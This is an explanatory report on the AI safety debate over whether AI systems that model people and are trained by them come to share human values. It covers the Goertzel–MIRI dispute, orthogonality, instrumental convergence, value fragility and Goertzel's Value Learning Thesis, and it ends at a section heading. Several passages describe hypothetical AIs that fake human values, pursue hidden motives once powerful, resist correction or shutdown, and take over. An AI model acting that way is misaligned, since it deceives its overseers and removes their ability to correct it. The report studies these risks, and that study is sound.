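# Will AI systems model people and deal with them, and does that make them safer?

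## The question and the dispute it came from

Many AI systems talk to people, work for them, or learn from what they have written. To do this well, a system may need an internal picture of what people believe, want and are likely to do. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm, disagree about whether such a picture makes very capable systems more or less dangerous. Some expect that systems built for human purposes and taught among humans will come to share human concerns. Others doubt this, and a few would rather build systems that know as little about people as possible, because a system cannot easily manipulate people it does not understand.

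An early exchange in this dispute took place in 2010, in an online course called "Singularity Studies" at Rutgers University in New Jersey. The singularity is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and transform the world. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel taught the course with his father Ted, a sociologist at Rutgers. Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer, came from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Ben Goertzel retold their exchange in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director.

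As Goertzel remembered it, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its builders had based it on an explicit theory of how to make it friendly. When Goertzel asked for an argument, Salamon replied that if one picks a mind at random from "mind space", the set of all possible minds, the odds that it will be friendly to humans are effectively zero. Goertzel answered that this random-mind argument had no bearing on his work, because "nobody is advocating building a random mind". He and others proposed to build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, though more consistent than people are in acting on its goals, and then to raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. Salamon, he recalled, fell back on the weaker claim that the risk was still above zero, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe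 than sorry.

This is only Goertzel's account, and he said he was paraphrasing. He also said he'd had much the same argument with five other people from the institute's circle, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known thinker. Muehlhauser wrote that he sympathised, if Goertzel was remembering correctly. He conceded that many at the institute believed AGI would be deadly without such a theory, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for this that satisfied him.

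The two sides were closer than their exchange suggests. The Kurzweil Library's *Rutgers plans online course on the Singularity* described Goertzel as the Singularity Institute's Director of Applied Research, and in 2008 the institute helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build an AGI. Goertzel and Muehlhauser both expected AGI within the century and thought it could wipe out humanity.

They disagreed about how likely that was. In October 2010 Goertzel wrote an essay, carried on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), against what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This is the claim that progress towards advanced AGI is highly likely to end the human race unless the design is provably safe or close to it. Goertzel had found no careful statement of the case for this claim, so he put one together from four premises. One was the random-mind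 argument. Another was that human values are complex and fragile, so a system with roughly human-like values might still go badly wrong. The third was that a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI rapidly improves itself beyond human control, is fairly likely. The fourth was that a hard takeoff will probably end badly unless the system was provably friendly at the start.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but objected that it did not apply to anything he or anyone else planned to build. He doubted the other three premises much more. The premise about fragile values deserves more attention than it got in his account of the class, because it does apply to a mind that somebody designs with care. The institute's case therefore never depended on random minds alone, even if its members tended to bring them up first.

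The argument continued after the institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). When Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Goertzel responded with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He repeated his objection that developers will create something more like "mind children", which start out with some version of human values and a purpose of serving at least some humans. In a later debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira made the disagreement more exact by separating three claims: that an extremely intelligent system with repugnant values is possible, that such systems make up a large share of the possible ones, and that people are going to build one. Goertzel thought the first claim was probably true and was less sure about the second. Both agreed that what matters is which systems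 people will build.

### Three questions about the systems people build

One question is whether those systems will contain human models. In this report, a human model is any representation inside an AI system that lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or will do. It can be crude or detailed, and it need not be a separate, labelled part of the system. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation between Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind. Shah proposed rating the amount of modelling on a scale from 0 to 10, because he thought a yes-or-no answer leads people to say too many wrong things.

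Some AI systems are human-facing, meaning that their developers built them to talk to, work for or learn from people. A human-facing system doesn't necessarily have a rich human model. A telephone menu, for example, deals with thousands of callers a day and has almost none. A system that solves physics problems and never communicates with anyone could still have a detailed human model if it first learned from a large collection of human writing.

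Does modeling people or dealing with them raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future? Shapira divides the case for doom into whether a superintelligent AI *can* kill everyone and whether it *will*, and an AI's model of people plausibly affects both. A system that predicts people well has more means of deceiving them. It can also better work out what they would want it to do, though that only helps if it has a reason to act on it. Someone can therefore be certain that future systems will model people and deal with them constantly, and still not know whether this makes the systems safer.

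In 2010, Goertzel worried less about an AGI turning on humanity than about "nasty humans" getting hold of an early one and using it for massive destruction. A system that understood people thoroughly and did exactly what its owner asked would still be dangerous if the owner wanted to use it that way.

### Knowing about people, being like them and caring about them

People muddle the dispute when they treat three properties as one. A system *knows about* people to the extent that it has a model of them. It *is like* people to the extent that its mind works like theirs. It *cares about* people if their welfare is one of the goals it acts on, regardless of what, if anything, it feels.

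Each can occur without the other two. Software that picks advertisements can predict what a person will click on, but it doesn't resemble a human mind or do anything for anyone's sake. A newborn baby has a human mind, but it cannot yet predict what other people believe or look after their interests. Caring alone requires an invented example, such as an alien that picks up a faint radio signal from Earth and wishes the senders well, with no idea what they are or what would be good for them.

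Goertzel's proposal at Rutgers contained all three. The human-like design was meant to make the system resemble people, the upbringing to teach it about them, and the friendly-looking goals to make it care about them. That is a reasonable aim, but success with one part does not guarantee the others. Readers who commented on his debate with Muehlhauser noticed some of this. One observed that the institute's supporters pictured an AGI as a computer program, while Goertzel pictured something closer to a person. Another added that if one starts from the person, human-like values seem likely to follow. A third replied that thinking of an AI as human-like does not make it so. A fourth in effect asked for knowledge and care with as little likeness as possible, wanting a powerful AI to resemble a person in its awareness of what humans want but not in how it reasons, since human biases and moral intuitions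 are so unreliable.

Psychopaths are the clearest case against treating these properties as one. They came up on LessWrong, a forum popular with the institute's supporters, in a 2010 thread called *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*. One participant argued that any mind above a certain level of intelligence must have empathy, because without it the mind would forgo too many gains from cooperation. Others replied that psychopaths have human minds, and some are unusually good at manipulating people, but they do not care about them. The first participant answered that psychopaths are neither intelligent enough nor long-lived enough to miss out on all of those gains. That may be right, and the example cannot rule out that a far greater intelligence would be kind. But it shows that a mind can understand people and resemble them while being indifferent to their welfare.

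### How developers make a general AI system

In 2010, both sides were arguing about machines that nobody had built. Developers now make general-purpose systems by a fairly standard process, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Much of the later argument depends on the details of that process.

The core of such a system is a neural network, a very large set of connected, simple processing units arranged in layers. Numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. Programmers give the network examples rather than writing out what it should do, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

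The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather and clean an immense number of examples from the internet, which for a language model are mostly text that people wrote. The network takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The algorithm compares this prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the network would have predicted the text better. Repeating this across the whole collection takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which can continue almost any kind of text but has no set task.

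Pretraining matters here because so much writing is about people. If a woman in a story hides a letter from her husband, a network that keeps track of what the husband knows will predict the next page better than one that does not. Training favours whatever improves prediction, so it pushes the network towards forming a model of humans even though nobody designed it to do so. Researchers have to find out by experiment how much of such a model forms.

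Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. In one part of it, the model learns from more examples, which developers choose for the purpose, such as a large set of radiological images for a medical model. The other main part is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things out and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people who judge the system's answers. Usually a second model learns to predict their judgements so that it can score far more answers than they could read. In tasks where a program can tell whether an answer is right, the score can also come from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on a piece of code. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

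Human ratings reward a system for pleasing the raters, so it helps to predict what they like, whereas an automatic check on a sum doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. How much a system gains from modelling people therefore depends partly on the balance between these two sources of reward and pretraining, and that balance has been shifting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements through 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, while earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more data and computing power in pretraining. The new "reasoning" systems improved most in mathematics, coding and science.

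AI systems released to the public usually include more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers may also add filters that block harmful material, or software that lets a model plan ahead and act in the world. They can therefore restrain a system in ways that do not depend on its weights.

Developers choose the data, instruct the raters and write the tests to suit intended uses, and an algorithm sets the weights. The resulting systems are therefore not random draws from mind space, but they are not quite what Goertzel envisioned either. In 2012 he described OpenCog, then about half finished, as a future childlike mind that teachers would educate by living and working with it. He still holds that language models lack the design that human-level AGI requires.

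### Four positions

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI hold that a very capable AI system will be indifferent to people unless its developers give it the right goals, which they consider difficult. Goertzel holds that systems that people design to be benevolent and teach through shared experience will probably develop values close enough to human ones. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urge caution about designs that rely on human models and want more work on designs that don't. Shah doubts that there is a plausible route to success with very little human modelling, so he wants much more work on human oversight of how a system reasons, although such oversight is likely to teach the system about its overseers.

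The positions overlap more than this suggests. Someone can expect AI to be indifferent to people by default and, for that reason, want the most capable systems to know little about them. Garrabrant was a research fellow at MIRI when he and Ramana Kumar, a DeepMind scientist, made their case. Shah agreed that it would be worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

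## The view that AI systems will be indifferent to people unless that is prevented

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI expect a superhuman AI to want something that has nothing to do with people, rather than to hate them, and they think this would be enough to kill everyone. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, shortly before his book with Yudkowsky came out, Soares said that if AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

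The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the reasoning at greater length in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, improving one's technology and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More computers would let it calculate more decimals, and people are made of matter it could use and might get in its way. Such an AI might cooperate with people for years, but only as long as it expected this to yield more decimals than getting rid of people would.

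Being useful to the system would therefore protect people only until it found something more useful. One of the main points of *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the example of horses, which have lost most of their economic use. Those that remain are here because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having people around would likewise keep them. Soares wants researchers to aim for such an AI, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to make one.

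All this describes what a powerful and indifferent system would do, but gives no reason to expect that developers will build one. People who hold this view have offered two separate reasons, and critics who refute one often believe they have refuted both. The random-mind argument is based on a count of the minds that could exist. The other argument is about what could go wrong when a developer tries hard to give a machine human goals.

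### Counting possible minds

Salamon stated the random-mind argument in a sentence. With its steps filled in from the writings of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Mind space is enormous, and human minds occupy a tiny corner of it.
2. Almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a mind can be extremely intelligent and not care about people.
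3. Very few final goals would lead a powerful mind to keep people alive and well, because human values have many parts and leaving out even one can ruin the result.
4. Building an AI is enough like drawing a mind at random that a rare kind of mind is an unlikely result.

On this view, a very capable AI will almost certainly not look after people. The view rests on a counting argument, which is an argument that an outcome is likely because more possible cases lead to it than to the alternatives.

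Few people dispute that human minds are a small part of the range of possible minds. Bostrom illustrated this by comparing the political thinker Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but their brains had the same layers and types of neuron, and the two are very similar compared with all the other minds that could exist.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allowed for small exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system whose goal was to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is aimed at people who expect a superintelligent machine to be kind because of its intelligence,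 perhaps because it would discover what is truly right. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts to discover. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future suffering except any that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and a machine needs only that skill to be powerful.

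The thesis, however, concerns what is possible. Bostrom noted that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent system whatever goal one likes. He also listed ways to predict a system's goals even if the thesis is true. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they chose, and a machine made by copying a human brain might keep that person's motives. In 2016 Econlib, an economics website, published a reply to Yudkowsky that relies on this difference between what is possible and what is likely. Its writer called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice, humanity included. The writer argued that Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, and found that premise plausible only because many governments would create such AIs on purpose.

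The premise about rare goals comes from Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that a future "not shaped by a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals" would contain almost nothing of worth. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the wish not to do the same thing over and over might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of having made a discovery or found the perfect lover, but not care whether it had.

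Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored, because human boredom is one particular product of evolution. He considered expected utility maximisers, which are agents that give every outcome a numerical score and choose the action with the highest average score. Such an agent has reason to explore only while it might find something better. After that, he wrote, the vast majority of possible expected utility maximisers would keep repeating the best option they had found.

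His essay is about whether the future would be worth anything, not whether people would survive. A world without novelty would be a terrible waste, but it might still have people in it. The essay also shows only that *leaving out* a value can be disastrous, and adding strange ones may do much less harm. *On the fragility of values*, a later post on LessWrong, considers an AI that maximises the sum of two scores: W, which captures human values in full, and U, which measures something else. If the AI can score very well on W without lowering U much, the world it runs will be good. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once somebody has defined them completely, and that defining them is the fragile part.

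### From shares to probabilities

The premise that building an AI resembles a random draw is used to get from how many possible minds there are to which one people will build. That step requires a probability measure over mind space, which assigns a probability to each possible mind, and some reason to think that AI development at least roughly follows it.

Choosing a probability measure over possible minds is already a problem, because they cannot all be given the same chance. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treated minds as software and proved that there are infinitely many of them. Their chances must add up to one, but infinitely many equal chances add up to infinity if each is above zero, and to zero if each is zero.

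In 2008 Yudkowsky considered only the minds that a trillion bits could specify, which makes the set of possible minds finite. Half of all strings of up to a trillion bits are exactly a trillion bits long, so choosing among them with equal probability would nearly always produce a mind whose specification is close to the maximum length. Giving shorter programs more weight would produce quite different minds. Yudkowsky himself advised that, with so many possible minds, people should distrust any claim that all minds do a certain thing or that none do.

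Yudkowsky came closest to offering a measure later that year, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008). A television crew asked an Australian what his odds of winning a new lottery were, and he said fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. His mistake was to treat "win" and "not win" as equally likely instead of spreading his belief evenly over all the combinations of balls. Yudkowsky called "you won't win the lottery" an antiprediction, meaning a statement that sounds like a bold forecast but only requires not betting on a tiny region of the possibilities that happens to have caught someone's attention. In his view, "aliens won't have a sense of humour" is another, because minds with humour fill only a small part of the space of possible minds.

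The comparison works for a lottery because the machine mixes the balls, but nobody has pointed to a similar fact about AI laboratories. One reader of the post noted that drawing a space with an axis for each mental trait does not show which combinations can exist. Another argued that generally useful traits will be common among minds, so a trait that humans have is more likely to appear in other minds than its share of the space would suggest. A third replied that there are many other ways evolution could solve the problems that humour solves.

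How much a count is worth depends on how strongly the developers' efforts favour one kind of mind over another. Call this the selection factor, meaning how many times likelier they are to end up with any given friendly mind than with any given unfriendly one. Then

odds that the system is friendly = (friendly minds ÷ unfriendly minds) × selection factor.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one mind in a million is friendly. If the design process favours friendly minds ten-million-fold, the odds that the system will be friendly are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If it favours them only ten-thousand-fold, the odds are 1 to 100, or about 1%. The share of friendly minds is the same in both cases, so that share alone does not determine how likely the system is to be friendly.

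People routinely achieve factors as large as ten million when they know exactly what they want and can see whether they have got it. For example, somebody who hits ten letter keys at random has about one chance in 141 trillion of typing "friendship", but anyone who can type will manage it at the first attempt. The two sides disagree about whether developers are in that position with an AI's goals, and counting minds cannot settle this. The factor could even be less than one, in which case the process would favour unfriendly minds. Bostrom thought it probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. He was picturing programmers who engineer a goal system directly, and for them a simple goal would be less work.

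A software developer commenting on Kaj Sotala's draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012) raised a further difficulty with random draws. He or she pointed out that random code crashes almost every time. Most of the programs that don't crash are simple infinite loops, and after those come simple loops that count or do something similar. An AI that runs on human hardware, keeps working and improves itself is therefore already very far from random.

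Another commenter suggested a repair, taking a working AI and giving it a random utility function, or rule for scoring outcomes. Such a rule would favour some random arrangement of the universe, and most arrangements have no humans in them. The developer replied that random code for a utility function would mostly crash too, and that the simplest of the functions that did run would dominate. He proposed, half in jest, a rival theory called "Greenpeace by default". He guessed that the simplest goals that let a system improve itself without harming itself would probably make it protective of life in general.

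He admitted that this was speculation, and an opponent reasonably asked why such a system would care about all life. But he had shown that weighting the possibilities differently can lead to the opposite conclusion. The repair removes the broken programs, but it assumes that somebody will install goals at random, and Goertzel had already said in 2010 that nobody was proposing to do that.

### Sotala's argument from mistaken concepts

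Sotala, who worked for the Singularity Institute when he wrote the draft, began by conceding that Goertzel had "a valid complaint". He therefore dropped the argument about random minds and set out to show that even an AGI raised carefully, as Goertzel had proposed, would still have a very large chance of being unfriendly.

Sotala's draft has eight premises. The first is that at some stage people will no longer control the AGI's goals or behaviour, so the goals it has by then are the ones that count. The second, which is the most important for the wider dispute, is that it does not matter whether the AGI eventually understands what its builders wanted unless that understanding guides its actions in the right way. To get this guidance, the builders have to define both their intentions and the concepts those intentions contain. But everyday concepts are complicated, and most have no fully satisfactory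 definition.

The builders might let the machine learn the concepts from human behaviour instead. Sotala argued that the same behaviour fits too many different concepts. If the builders showed a system a million scenes and marked the ones in which people are happy, the people in nearly all of the marked scenes would be smiling, saying that they are content and getting things they want. A system that took "happy" to mean "smiling" would sort almost every scene correctly. People learn much the same concept because they share inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to generalise in one way rather than another. Sotala thought that a machine without those biases would most likely learn a different concept, even if it seemed to have learned the right one.

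In a system that only sorts pictures, a difference between its concept of happiness and ours would cause a few odd mistakes. A powerful system trying to produce as much happiness as possible would look for the easiest way to do it, and might well find one that fits its concept of happiness but not ours, such as fixing everybody's face in a smile. This is what Sotala meant when he wrote that an AGI may exploit any difference between its concepts and ours. He suggested that an AGI could be right about nearly everything and still destroy humanity because it had a slightly different concept of time. His last premise is that the machine's concepts will probably be hard to read, so nobody could check them properly.

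Sotala argues that even well-meaning, competent people who know what they want lack a reliable way to pass it on to an AI. This argument doesn't depend on a random draw, but it does depend on the fragility of value. One commenter suspected that Goertzel would reject that premise, since he had proposed "Growth, Choice, and Joy" as a sufficient set of values.

A participant writing as XiXiDu objected most persistently, and said he was playing the critic to help Sotala improve the draft. He asked why an AGI, if someone gave it the goal "Make people happy", would not work out what that person meant and do it. He argued that a system with superhuman intelligence ought to be able to tell a sensible reading of its goals from a foolish one.

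Sotala answered that an AGI's program is "not something that the AGI interprets, but rather something that it is". He compared it to hunger. People just get hungry, whether or not eating would serve the purpose for which hunger evolved. They can think about why they get hungry, but when they do, they judge the matter by their own values. Sotala added that if he found out he was a robot that a scientist had built for some purpose, he would not want to rewrite himself to serve it.

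XiXiDu said that an AGI might be more like a believer trying to follow God's law than like a hungry person. He also pointed out that existing software seemed to manage without deep understanding. Google Maps, for example, does not misinterpret a request for directions to McDonald's. Somebody replied that there were a few highly inconvenient exceptions, and that a human travel agent would do much better.

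XiXiDu has turned out to be largely right about interpretation. Current language models usually interpret loosely worded requests as the writer meant them, which makes it harder to believe that a capable system would mislearn ordinary concepts. But a system can know what people meant without trying to do it, which was the point of Sotala's reply. XiXiDu's believer *wants* to obey God, whereas someone would have to give a machine the wish to do what people mean.

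Sotala did not show that nobody can make an AI system care about people. A commenter observed that programmers would probably design an AGI to ask people for help in working out its goals, and that the draft had not dealt with this properly. Another doubted that an AGI needs goals at all, since a system that only predicted the future might be very useful without having any. Someone replied that people who acted on predictions they could not fully understand might produce results they could not control.

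### Grown rather than designed

In 2012 both Sotala and his critics imagined programmers who would write a goal or define a concept. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that AI developers no longer work this way. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*, "Grown, Not Crafted", contrasts modern AIs with traditional handcrafted software. The author of an ordinary program can usually explain why each line is there. No one decides what any particular weight in a trained network is for, so a developer has no place to write down a goal or look one up afterwards.

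Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote the book's conclusion from this. Yudkowsky and Soares write that there "will not be a simple, predictable relationship" between what developers imagine they are ordering and what the AI actually gets trained to do, which motives it develops, and how it satisfies those motives once it has more power.

A company might want an AI tutor that helps children learn, and train it on the ratings that pupils give after each lesson. This rewards lessons that pupils like, which is slightly different from rewarding lessons that teach them something. Many motives could lead the tutor to earn good ratings. It might come to want children to learn, or to want high ratings, or to want some feature of a conversation that tends to go with high ratings and that no human has a word for. While the tutor can only teach, all three motives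 would produce much the same behavior. If it became powerful enough to get what it wanted in other ways, it could satisfy either of the last two without any children.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this view by comparing training to evolution. A taste for energy-rich food helped human ancestors survive, but nobody who studied those ancestors could easily have predicted ice cream. They argue that training will likewise leave AIs with preferences that are practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

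Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think the comparison with natural selection fails. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the algorithm used to train a neural network, adjusts every weight directly. They consider this much closer to how a person learns. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably come to think so too.

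They are right that training gives far finer control than evolution did. But training adjusts a system in response to what it does, so two motives that lead to the same behaviour during training will earn the same score. Their example also relies on a human learner, and Sotala worried that a machine might generalise differently from a child who had seen the same things.

Barnett and his colleagues have a stronger case when Yudkowsky and Soares return to counting possible goals. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly character, and that most of these would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett and his colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could also have many ungenerous motives, but nobody concludes without specific evidence that the co-worker is a poisoner. People have long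 experience of co-workers and very little of powerful AIs, so they have less reason to feel safe with an AI, but they have no better reason to treat all its possible goals as equally likely. The counting argument again leaves out the selection factor. Estimating that factor would take evidence about how training works, and Yudkowsky and Soares do try to provide some.

Their case is stronger when they explain why giving an AI almost the right values might not be good enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, they warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice. They grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI might pick up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" and spend a billionth of the universe's resources on it. That could still go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish,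 including someone's wish to destroy humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous animals.

They present these as illustrations, not predictions. They also distinguish between giving an AI some human-like values and giving it the whole set at a low weight, and only the second resembles the AI that adds W to U.

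In a footnote on the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that developers would not have to list every human value, because they could in theory build an AI that wants to do what people mean. This is close to what XiXiDu had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that humanity might one day manage it, and they describe caring about people in the right way as a narrow but not impossible target. They think it is a pipe dream with AIs that people grow rather than craft, especially when companies are racing each other. In practice, they consider it more important that an AI let people correct it when they discover a mistake, and they expect this willingness to be hard to preserve as the AI becomes more capable. Lawfare's review of their book listed the difficulty of alignment, or getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend, as the first of three questions they had not settled.

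They also argue that developers will not be able to learn from their worst mistakes. While an AI is weak, people can study it and change it. Once it is strong enough to kill everyone and to resist being changed, the developers' methods must already work, and nobody can test them under those conditions beforehand. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between these stages is so sharp. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which cannot take over the world. They say AIs will pass through a similar middle stage, when people can still notice and fix problems, as OpenAI did from one version of its language models to the next. That would help a great deal with visible faults, but developers would see no fault to fix in a system that behaved well only because it was not yet strong enough to do otherwise.

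## The view that systems built and taught by people will come to share their values

Although Goertzel named this reasoning the "Scary Idea", he accepts much of it. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) summarized the outlook that Bostrom shares with Yudkowsky in six claims. He tended to agree with the first four, including the claim that a human-level AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can freely rewrite itself will probably end up with different goals. He partly agreed with the fifth, that those goals will have little to do with human values. He thought the sixth, that humanity would then quite likely come to an end, was mostly wrong.

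So he does not promise that an AGI will keep the values people teach it. He thinks a system that people design for good ends and raise among themselves starts out very different from most possible minds, and that nobody has shown its later changes would probably be fatal to people.

In the review, Goertzel wrote that AGIs will "grow up from a specific starting-point", the systems that people create, use, teach and talk to. He expected contact with people and the physical world to shape them as they modify themselves. This expands his old reply to Salamon, and he treated Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in much the same way. He pointed out that the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about that. He wanted to know which goals are likely to go with which kinds of intelligence in practice.

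This is a good answer to the random-mind argument, but a weaker one to the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and stay in existence. Goertzel objected that Bostrom's "wide range" of goals could mean 90% of them or 0.01%, and that the AGIs people build may fall outside it. But the claim doesn't depend only on how many goals it covers. An AGI that people had taught to cure diseases would also have a use for more computers and a reason to avoid being switched off.

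Goertzel also suspected that such aims are a product of human evolution. He wrote that expecting them in a superintelligence is a bit like a dog assuming that all future super-dogs will mainly want sex, meat and running around in fields. He may be right about minds that far beyond ours, but an AGI near the human level is less mysterious, and people would have to raise it.

### Values that nobody can write down

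Yudkowsky argues that human values are too complicated to specify. Goertzel agrees, but he concludes that an AGI would learn them better by interacting with people in real life than from definitions. In his 2010 essay on the IEET site, he wrote that people grasp values largely through practical know-how, empathy and memories of particular events, and much less through statements. For example, someone who is good at comforting a grieving friend could probably not write down the rules for doing it. If people hold their values in this form, a list of definitions is a poor way to pass them on. Goertzel admitted, though, that teaching through interaction does not lend itself to guarantees.

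Bostrom's book gives several examples similar to Sotala's fixed smiles, in which a machine carries out an instruction with disastrous results. Goertzel thought these refuted simplistic ways of building and instructing a machine, and asked what would happen with an AI that had no formula to maximise and absorbed complex values from living among people. He immediately conceded that such an AI "could still learn the wrong lessons".

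*Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), a blog post about his own AGI project, gives his most detailed picture of how this might work. Programmers would give the system eight starting goals. Joy, growth, choice and continuity come from his philosophy, Cosmism, which places such general values above the particulars of present-day humanity. The others are novelty, human pleasure and fulfilment, people's pleasure with the AGI itself, and self-preservation. The programmers would state most of these in ordinary language and tell the system not to obsess over the wording. The system would learn what people mean by these goals, and which smaller goals serve them, through "all sorts of joint activity with humans" and not just through reward and punishment.

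The same post describes how this could fail. Measuring novelty exactly would take too much computation, so the system would use rough substitutes. If these were bad, it might believe it was finding novelty when it wasn't, and that improving the substitutes wasn't worth the effort. Goertzel noted that the same could happen with the goal of helping people be pleased and fulfilled. This is very close to Sotala's worry about mistaken concepts. Telling the system not to take its goals too literally helps only if it already acts on what people mean.

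### The Value Learning Thesis

Goertzel made his view more exact in a 2015 essay on the IEET site and then in a journal article. He built on an argument by Richard Loosemore, another critic of Bostrom, about an AI whose goal is to "maximize human happiness". The AI puts people on dopamine drips even though it understands perfectly well that they would hate it. Loosemore asked why such an AI would not have behaved like this all along. For example, when told to put a red block on a green one, it would have written a sonnet, while agreeing that sonnets have nothing to do with blocks. He argued that a system this broken could hardly be a threat to anyone.

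Goertzel did not fully follow Loosemore's reasoning, but he shared the intuition. The argument shows that a dangerous AI must be competent at many things, but not that passing the early tests reveals the AI's goals. An AI that wanted only its teachers' approval would also stack the blocks correctly.

Goertzel's own version, the Value Learning Thesis, has four conditions:

1. Over some period, a system's general intelligence rises from below the human level to the human level.
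2. People teach it to maintain some variety of human values, with reasonable consistency and thoroughness.
3. They teach these values as they arise in the system's own dealings with people in various real-life situations, and not just in the abstract.
4. The system does not have much computing power beyond the minimum it needs to do what its teachers ask.

If all four hold, the system will very likely act in basic accordance with human values once it reaches the human level, and judge human actions by those values. Goertzel intended the thesis to cover growing children as well as most realistic AGIs.

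Goertzel believes this because faking human values takes more effort than having them. A system that fakes them has to work out what its teachers would want in every situation, keep track of its own different aims, and make sure that the two never visibly conflict, while a system that has the values can simply act on them. Goertzel compared this to how a web of lies soon becomes hard to manage, and how people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He also pointed to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. On his reading, the brain saves effort by simulating other minds with the same machinery it uses to run itself, and this is much easier for a creature that shares their values.

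Unlike most arguments on this side, this one gives a reason why modelling people and caring about them might go together. But it compares only two possibilities, having human values and faking them. A system could also sincerely hold a simpler value that its teachers cannot tell from their own. Sotala's system, which took "happy" to mean "smiling", was not pretending. If computing power is scarce, the value that needs the least of it while still satisfying the teachers has the advantage. The more complicated human values are, the more likely it is that a value needing less computing power will satisfy them.

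Today's systems meet the conditions unevenly. Their abilities start low and rise during training, but they have passed most people in some subjects before catching up in others, so they don't reach the human level at a single moment. And while a child learns how the world works and how to treat people at the same time, a language model gets most of its general knowledge in pretraining, and developers do much of their deliberate teaching about conduct afterwards.

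The second condition holds to some degree. Developers work hard to teach models how to behave, but the people who rate answers disagree with each other, and a model learns nothing about kindness from an automatic check on a piece of code. The third holds less well. In pretraining, a model is trained on countless descriptions of human life but does not take part in it, and raters mostly judge its answers rather than work with it on a shared task for months. Millions of people talk to the finished models, but the weights do not normally change during these conversations.

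The fourth condition probably fails. A model that can work through advanced mathematics has plenty of capacity to spare when somebody asks it for a recipe, and developers now provide extra computing power so that it can reason for longer. The argument about the resources that pretending takes depends on those resources being scarce, so the thesis gives little support to the hope that present methods will instil human values. Goertzel might not mind, because he wants to build AGI differently. But any system that becomes far more capable than its teachers, including his, will find their requests easy.

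### What happens after the system starts to change itself

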